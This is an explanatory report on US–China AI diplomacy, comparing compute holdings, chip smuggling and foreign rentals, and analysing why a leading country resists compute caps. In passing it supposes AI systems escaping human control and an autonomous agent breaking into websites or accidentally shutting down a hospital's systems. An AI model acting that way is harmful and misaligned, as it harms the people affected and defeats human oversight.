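# Unequal computing power and the prospects for US–China agreements on AI

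## What would an AI agreement between the United States and China limit, and how far have talks got?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government sees AI as a source of economic and military strength. Officials in both countries also speak of shared risks, such as AI systems that escape human control or help criminals attack computer networks. The two governments have discussed these risks intermittently since 2024.

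Many proposals for a more ambitious agreement would limit compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Compute comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers, and American companies and agencies own or control far more of these chips than Chinese ones do. This makes the United States the leader in compute and China the follower, so a rule that looks even-handed may burden one country much more than the other.

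### Why chips and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers need these chips first to train a model, which means software adjusts billions of numerical settings step by step until the model performs well on its training material. They then need them to run the model, because every answer takes further calculation. Running one copy for one user takes little computing power, but running millions of copies, or systems that work on a task for hours, takes a great deal. A data center is a building that houses the chips and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let thousands of them work on one job.

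The computation in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Five thousand of the same chips would reach that total in 200 days.

Chips attract attention as a possible target for limits because they are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, code or a finished model at almost no cost, and skilled researchers change employers. Chips are physical objects that governments could count, at least in principle. An advanced chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, only a few companies can manufacture one, and a large data center and its demand for power are easy to notice. Because developers need chips both to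 train models and to run them, a limit would affect how capable a country's models become and how widely it can use them.

Counting a country's chips is complicated because the country can also use chips it does not own. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centers in third countries, and on November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop them from using advanced American chips that way. The new rule, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, requires licenses for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Negotiators would have to decide whether an agreement covers only compute holdings, meaning the chips a country's firms and government own or control, or also the capacity they rent abroad.

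### Limits, inspections and rules on use

An AI agreement could contain three kinds of commitment. The first is a limit on compute, such as a promise by each country to hold no more than a million advanced AI chips. The second is a right of inspection, such as permission for foreign officials to enter a data center and count the chips. Inspection needs the inspected country's cooperation, which may also take the form of declarations or installed sensors. Unilateral monitoring doesn't, because a government can watch its rival through satellites, spies and public records. The third is a use restriction, which governs what AI may do without limiting chips. The standard example is a ban on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which is close to what the two countries' presidents affirmed in 2024.

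Governments can combine these commitments or accept one without the others. For example, two countries could limit chips and rely on satellites to detect cheating, or they could restrict a use of AI without agreeing on any checks.

A limit on compute can take four forms. As a made-up example, suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20.

- An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for both countries, so that under a ceiling of 150 either of them could grow to 150.
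- A freeze holds each country at its present level, here 100 and 20.
- A ratio cap gives the two countries different maximums in an agreed proportion, and a proportion of five to two might allow 150 and 60.
- A training-run threshold limits the computation that goes into any one AI model, say to 10^26 operations, whatever the country's total holdings.

An equal ceiling, a freeze and a ratio cap would all limit how many chips a country has. A training-run threshold would instead limit how much computation a developer could use to train a single model, so a country could own any number of chips and still comply.

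### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and direct official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years.

Talks became a prospect again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days after the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards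 for trade and investment, but it does not mention AI.

Despite that omission, the administration was probably interested in the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the trade negotiations, counted upcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. Asia Society saw the lack of a parallel American statement as an early sign that the two governments' institutions were not equally ready to conduct the talks.

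Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. At those meetings, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House fact sheet on the summit that followed, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two results and also gives November for the next exchange.

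The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump had decided that American documents would call it "super intelligence", and the White House reported that both countries had agreed to the term. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice.

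The more important disagreement is over where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone and repeated China's wish for a central United Nations role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He is therefore unlikely to welcome a cap on chips, which account for much of that lead.

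The presidents announced the incident channel before its details were settled. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do heavy economic damage, such as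 an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

Even if a channel of this kind worked fully, the government sending an alert would decide what to disclose. The government receiving it would gain no right to inspect, whether by visiting a site, questioning a company or counting anything.

### What came out of Shenzhen in November

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said Washington wanted the next round of dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he tied the dialogue to the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation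 (APEC) summit.

Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue as a separate session. Neither Bessent's account of the trip nor the Chinese report of the presidents' meeting mentions one.

Those two accounts also differ on what the presidents settled. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. His remarks, as reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, do not mention the exchange of testing methods that he had forecast ten days earlier. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026),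 Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. His statement was a call for future effort and did not single out military decisions.

The two versions are compatible, since a military rule like the one Bessent described would be one way to keep AI under human control. But the evidence for the specific pledge is one American official's spoken account. The White House had not released a readout when HeadTopics reported on the meeting. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice more than a week after the summit. It seems safest to treat the pledge as a use restriction that only the American side has publicly spelled out.

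Chips were only a source of friction at the meeting. The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centers took effect on the day the presidents met, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Bessent said after the trip that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license. Export controls of this kind limit Chinese compute, but they are American law, so Washington can tighten or relax them without Beijing's agreement. They also do not limit what American companies may build at home.

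Since May 2026, neither government has announced anything that limits both countries' compute, in any of the four forms, or gives either country a right to inspect the other. The published commitments are to hold talks and give warnings. Bessent also described a restriction on military use, but neither government has announced a way to check it.

### Whether the talks can go further

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel at the council that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the present US–China relationship allows, VOA reported. He argued that cooperation is difficult because China, though behind the United States in AI, is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

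Asia Society accepts that rivalry matters but puts more weight on a practical obstacle, which is that in both countries the ability to test advanced models and the authority to act tend to lie with different people. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, evaluates models from the leading companies but cannot control their release, and China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a loose set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, probably starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, rather than a single arms control treaty.

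If weak institutions are the main obstacle, agreements should become more substantial as each government builds up its testing bodies and decides who speaks for it. If McGuire is right, better institutions would mostly lead to better-informed conversations, and anything larger would depend on how the competition develops. The Shenzhen meeting is a first, weak test of the two views. If Beijing confirms the military pledge that Bessent described, the two countries will have gone a step beyond September within two months, which would suggest that McGuire set the limit slightly too low. Nothing in the record so far suggests he is wrong about compute and inspection.

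## How unequal are American and Chinese compute holdings?

The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Other estimates of the American advantage are 11, 16 or 25 to 1, mainly because they measure different things. A country's compute can mean the chips installed in its data centers, chips its companies make in a year, chips it buys abroad, capacity it rents in other countries, or electricity it could use to run more chips.

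Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a chip that performs half as many operations per second counts as half an H100. This lets researchers add up very different chips, but it reflects only the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, thinks the measure probably overstates the usefulness of chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

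### Chips installed

The seven-to-one ratio comes from customs records and production data. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute has been growing. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter reporting Epoch's data.

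China received about 18 percent of the chips, but many of them were slow. A treaty that counted chips without adjusting for speed would make China's share of computing power look almost twice as large as it is.

An earlier estimate instead added up the capacity of known clusters of AI chips. In March 2025, the totals were about 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China, or nearly 8 to 1, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles Epoch's figures. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's cluster data through July 2025, treated the Chinese total as a lower bound because much of China's infrastructure is hard to see. The true ratio in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 8 to 1.

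These figures mostly describe where chips are, but compute holdings depend on who owns or controls them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centers are abroad.

### Chips made each year

Comparisons of annual output make the gap look much wider. In *2028* (2026), the American AI developer Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic describes the source only as an analysis of the two companies' product plans, but it is very probably the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which gives the same figures. Chris McGuire, who wrote it, also doubts that the US–China dialogue can go much further.

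According to TrendForce, a market research firm, McGuire combined the published performance of each company's chips with estimates of how many it could make. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. On those assumptions, Huawei's output of computing power falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though the number of chips it makes grows fivefold. Nvidia's output grows faster, partly because each new generation of its chips is much more powerful.

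Both Anthropic and McGuire have a position to defend. Anthropic uses the estimate to argue for tighter export controls, and it competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. McGuire's article argues for keeping the controls. He did try to err in Huawei's favor, and described his figure for 2025 as double the highest public estimate. That margin has since disappeared, because Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips that year, roughly the number he assumed.

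The conclusion for 2026 has held up better. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates it reaches only 6 percent.

The main bottleneck in China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip from sitting idle. China makes little of it. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to use only Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its factories can't pack circuits as densely as TSMC,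 the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

None of this directly measures the two countries' holdings. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, so its output overstates what the United States gains each year. But Nvidia is not the only American supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China also gets a large share of its compute from abroad.

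### Chips bought abroad, legally and illegally

China's legal chip purchases have depended on decisions by both the American and Chinese governments. Before April 2025, China imported H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. The US government then restricted H20 sales, but in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

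The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the department's conditions, which included testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the quantity going to American customers. The chips also carried a 25 percent tariff.

Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This time Beijing held up the chips, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. By November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing's reluctance would matter if Washington ever offered chip sales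 in exchange for China accepting a limit.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Under pressure from Trump, Nvidia's board has since reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest that the H200 can still be licensed, but Nvidia has not announced that shipments will resume.

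Smuggling has probably brought in more compute than the H20 did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways:

- They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up for cases nobody has detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
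- They multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one probably sells, which gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but some of the same cases appear in both, so the second is only a partial check on the first. Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

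### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies rent capacity in foreign data centers, which doesn't count toward their compute holdings but can train and run models just as well. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that in November 2026 rented capacity made up a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies and a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models. The share is larger for training these models because rented chips sit in much bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk puts the rented total at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and warns that its numbers are illustrative.

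According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold roughly 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The Commerce Department's November rule could cut off much of this supply, because exporters now need a license to supply any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented capacity the rule stops will delay the growth of China's most useful compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, and some companies may try to exploit its exemption for systems that only recommend content to users.

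### How the ratio changes

The gap between American and Chinese compute at the end of 2025 depends heavily on what one counts. Large American cloud companies owned about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post that uses Epoch AI's data. China had acquired about 1.2 million through legal imports and its own production. This figure is inferred from Epoch AI's statement that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal roughly a quarter of that total. For China's rented capacity, the table uses the May post's lower bound of 670,000.

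| Compute counted for China | China's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 | 13 to 1 |
| Adding 660,000 from smuggling | 1.9 | 9 to 1 |
| Adding 670,000 from renting | 2.5 | 6 to 1 |
| Adding the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 3.1 | 5 to 1 |

Some rented chips belong to American companies, but subtracting them from the American total would barely change the result. The last row is hypothetical. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 on paper, so letting all 600,000 into China would have increased the compute there by about a third. But the row leaves out everything American companies bought in 2026, so it understates their current advantage. The 11-to-1 figure, which Anthropic cites from another study, assumes that Washington further restricts China's access to American compute.

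China's total has grown since then. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, including rented capacity, and a colleague estimated 2.8 million from demand for AI services. A later study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, gives 4.6 million and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's November shares imply about six million. Some of the increase must reflect different methods, and it doesn't show that China is catching up, because worldwide sales of AI compute are growing about 2.5-fold a year and most new chips go to the United States.

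### Electricity for expansion

China is clearly ahead only in electricity. Heffernan, a market commentator, reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Heffernan argues that energy will determine which country wins.

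For now that seems unlikely, because China has too few chips to use its power advantage. By Heffernan's own estimate, the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026.

Cheap power helps China compensate for less efficient chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or fewer than 500 per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the American company OpenAI had about 1.7 million from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or almost 900 per megawatt. Power may matter sooner in the United States, where shortages could leave purchased chips idle and so slow the growth of the American lead.

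### Why the gap between models is smaller

The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind the best American ones, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The Institute used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, showed an even smaller difference. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Arena's ratings work much like chess ratings, so a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

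The gap may be wider in areas that matter more to governments. A joint US–UK assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, found that the model's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the latest American models. The assessment covers one model and one kind of skill. The Epoch index is broader but depends on which tests it includes, and Arena mostly measures what people like in ordinary use.

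The United States can have far more compute than China but only slightly better models, partly because each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the last. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, and that this alone would give it a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds only about three months to the lead.

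The institute attributes the difference between 13 months and 6.5 months to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission, and Beijing rejects the accusation. Distillation probably explains some of the difference, but how much is hard to say. ChinaTalk points out that a follower also benefits from seeing what has already worked, and may benefit from stolen models.

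National totals are also a poor guide to what any one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably goes to something other than the leading developers' work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's total, and used only about half of them, or roughly 850,000, for research and training. A Chinese company trying to match OpenAI's best model would need close to that many. China had more than that in total, but several Chinese companies share the country's chips and also need them to serve customers.

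Finally, tests measure how well one copy of a model performs, but compute also determines how many copies a country can run. China could therefore be six months behind on quality but much further behind on how widely it can use AI. Anthropic thinks the American lead in quality could also grow to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if Washington stops smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and use AI to speed up their research.

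### What outsiders can observe

The American figures are fairly reliable because they come largely from public companies' disclosures of sales and spending, but Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* cautions that delivered chips may take time to come online.

Outsiders can directly observe much less of the Chinese total. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, customs records show some of the servers crossing borders, and Huawei publishes its chips' specifications. Epoch estimated Horinger's capacity from images, a model of its cooling equipment, company statements, and assumptions about which chips Huawei had available. Outsiders must infer how many working chips Huawei makes, how many chips smugglers bring in, and who rents the capacity in foreign data centers, and Beijing may find this uncertainty useful.

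Uncertainty about smuggling alone changes the estimate considerably. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling has been discovered, and bases its central guess of 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the calculation above, the American advantage before counting rented capacity is about 11 to 1 at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips and about 6 to 1 at the high end.

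The estimated gap also depends on the unit of measurement. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 would be between 21:1 and 49:1, depending on whether the speed of Nvidia's newest chips is measured on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

These errors partly offset each other. Undercounting smuggled chips makes China look weaker than it is. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says the diverted shipments it found in trade records almost certainly understate the true volume. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents probably makes China look stronger than it is, because this measure ignores the weaknesses of Huawei's software.

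The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is the least certain figure. The May post's estimates range from 670,000 to about nine million H100-equivalents. The upper figure would give Chinese companies the use of more compute than remained for American ones, and nothing in ChinaTalk's tracking of individual sites suggests a figure close to that. But according to the post, no cloud company is known to share the number with the public or the US government.

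The November rule may change that, because it gives existing providers ninety days to obtain licenses and requires them to answer questions about who their customers are. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, by February 2027 it could have a much better estimate than any published so far.

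## Why would the country with more compute resist a cap?

Under an equal cap, the United States would have to stop adding chips years before China did. Washington would find a freeze or a ratio cap easier to accept, but either one would write China's disadvantage into a treaty. A hypothetical example shows how much each country would lose under each type of cap.

### What each cap would cost

As before, suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20, but now each doubles its compute every year. Without an agreement, they would have 400 and 80 after two years. The table compares that outcome with the results of four possible agreements.

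| Agreement | Leader has | Follower has | Leader gives up | Follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80 | – | – |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 80 | 300 | 0 |
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 300 | 60 |
| Ratio cap of 100 to 60 | 100 | 60 | 300 | 20 |
| Training-run threshold | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

After two years, the equal ceiling has left the leader with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, but it has not yet limited the follower. The follower's compute doubles every year, so it grows from 20 to the ceiling of 100 and draws level with the leader after about 2.3 years. A higher ceiling would only postpone this. If the ceiling were 400, the leader could grow for two years before stopping, and the follower would catch up about 2.3 years after that.

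A freeze looks fairer because it keeps the ratio at five to one and each country loses 75 percent of what it would have had. The losses are equal because both countries' compute would have grown at the same rate in the example. If the leader's compute would instead have grown 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as worldwide sales of AI compute, it would have reached 625 units, and the leader would lose 84 percent of that under a freeze. A leader that expects its advantage to widen therefore has a reason to dislike even a freeze.

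The ratio cap lets the follower triple its compute, which takes about 1.6 years. By the end of the second year, the follower has a quarter less compute than it would have had without the cap, and the leader has three quarters less. The leader's advantage has shrunk from 5 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

A training-run threshold stops the leader from training larger models than the follower can, although both countries keep all their chips. If the largest permitted run uses 10 units of compute, both countries can do one, which leaves the leader with 390 units and the follower with 70. The leader can use its extra compute to run more copies of its models or test more ideas in small experiments.

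The leader ends up with 100 units under the equal ceiling, the freeze and the ratio cap, so if it cared only about its own compute, it would have no reason to prefer one of them. In practice, it would almost certainly want the freeze, which leaves the follower with 20 units instead of 60 or 80. The follower would want the equal ceiling.

### Why the rival's gains matter

Political scientists call the leader's attitude a concern with relative gains. A country with this concern judges an agreement partly by how much its rival gains, so it may refuse one that would benefit both. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to the leader and 30 to the follower. If the leader subtracts more than half of the 20-point difference from its own gain, the result is negative and it will refuse the agreement.

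In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the political scientist Robert Powell models countries as worrying about a rival's gains only because the rival could turn them into military strength and use it against them. When war would do each country more harm than good, they can cooperate even if one gains more than the other. The leading country's concern about compute should therefore depend on whether its rival could use the extra chips to coerce or harm it.

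James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why a promise by the follower not to use its new strength that way may not be credible. No authority can enforce agreements between countries, so a country that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to accept its old share once it is strong enough to demand more. This commitment problem, as Fearon called it, can lead a declining country to fight early, even though both countries would do better with a settlement. The problem is worse when countries bargain over something that is itself a source of bargaining power, such as strategic territory or perhaps compute.

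A hypothetical example shows how a commitment problem could block an equal cap. Suppose the two countries divide benefits worth 100 a year. The leader can secure 80 while it is far ahead, but only 50 once the follower catches up. Competing in AI costs each country 5 a year.

- If they compete for five years, the leader ends up with 375 and the follower with 75.
- If they adopt an equal ceiling and the follower draws level after two years, the leader gets 310 and the follower gets 190.

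The ceiling creates 50 more in total than competition would, so the follower could pay the leader 90 and both would still be better off. But the follower would have to make most of that payment after it had caught up, when the leader could no longer force it to pay. Paying early wouldn't solve the problem either, because the follower receives only 40 in the first two years, and handing over all of it would leave the leader with only 350. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell identified large and rapid shifts in power as the general cause of this kind of failure. The rising country cannot offer enough in advance to make up for what its rival will lose.

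### The American case against caps

The American argument against caps makes four claims:

- Compute gives a country power.
- The American lead will last, or grow, if Washington protects it.
- China would keep whatever it gained by catching up, even if the agreement later collapsed.
- The United States could not regain a lead once it had lost it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the case for resisting most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. They argue that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it benefits when everyone else slows down. They also expect China to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They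 would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access without asking for its cooperation.

They expect cheating, so they oppose all limits, including ones that would favor the United States if both countries complied. If the leader in the example obeyed a freeze and the follower ignored it, the two would have 100 and 80 units after two years, the same as under an equal ceiling.

Chris McGuire doubts that the present talks can go much further, but he is less opposed to agreements in general. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that the two countries will eventually need to cooperate against dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. But he rejects relaxing export controls so that China can catch up first. Washington would then face the commitment problem, since it would have to hope that Beijing kept the agreement and did not use its stronger AI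 against American interests. He would tighten the controls and negotiate later from a wider lead.

Anthropic argues that parity would be dangerous for everyone, because developers in a close race would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. This is a good argument against letting the lead disappear without an agreement, as happens in the company's pessimistic scenario for 2028. It is a weaker argument against an equal cap that both countries obey, because neither could pull ahead by adding chips, though developers could still compete on algorithms and data.

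American politicians usually make a simpler argument. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. On this view, any Chinese gain is an American loss, which leaves little room for a cap.

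### Does more compute mean more power?

The best evidence that a lead in AI matters comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers can use the same skill to break into systems. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first opportunity to use it against American infrastructure.

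This shows that a better model can matter to national security, but not that a small lead decides who is stronger. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on education and AI, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military dominance. He notes that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also determine a country's strength. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that people who warn about a Chinese lead rarely specify which abilities they mean or how large the lead would have to be.

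Diminishing returns to compute also mean that a cap would reduce the leader's advantage by less than the cut in chips implies. At the Institute for Progress' rate of about three months per doubling of compute, a five-to-one advantage gives a lead of about seven and a half months, and the 100-to-60 cap would leave a lead of about two and a half. The leader would give up three quarters of its expected compute, but its lead would shrink by only about five months.

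This reply has two weaknesses. First, the number of copies a country can run still rises roughly in proportion to its chips, so a country with five times the compute can search about five times as much software for flaws. Second, diminishing returns also weaken the case for a cap. If extra chips improve models only slightly, taking chips away will do little to delay dangerous abilities.

### Will the lead last?

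Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound, because it speeds up the research that produces better algorithms. Anthropic and McGuire both think tighter export controls could extend the American lead to as much as two years.

Dodge and Hochberg give a more cautious forecast. They cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they say it will erode much sooner if enforcement stays this weak. They also say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this forecast. The forecast may still be right, but Claude's role is a reason to rely on the underlying estimates rather than the paper's summary.

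Chinese commentators say the lead is already disappearing. A Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of just 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. That figure matches the 39-point gap in Arena's ratings in March, which was 2.7 percent of the top Chinese model's score. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between two of them means very little.

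The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips, and one can widen while the other narrows. If Chinese developers can stay close by copying American models, then a large lead in compute protects the United States less than Anthropic's argument implies, and the country would lose less by accepting a cap. Anthropic responds that Washington can stop much of the copying, and that tighter chip controls would make copying harder because it takes a minimum amount of compute.

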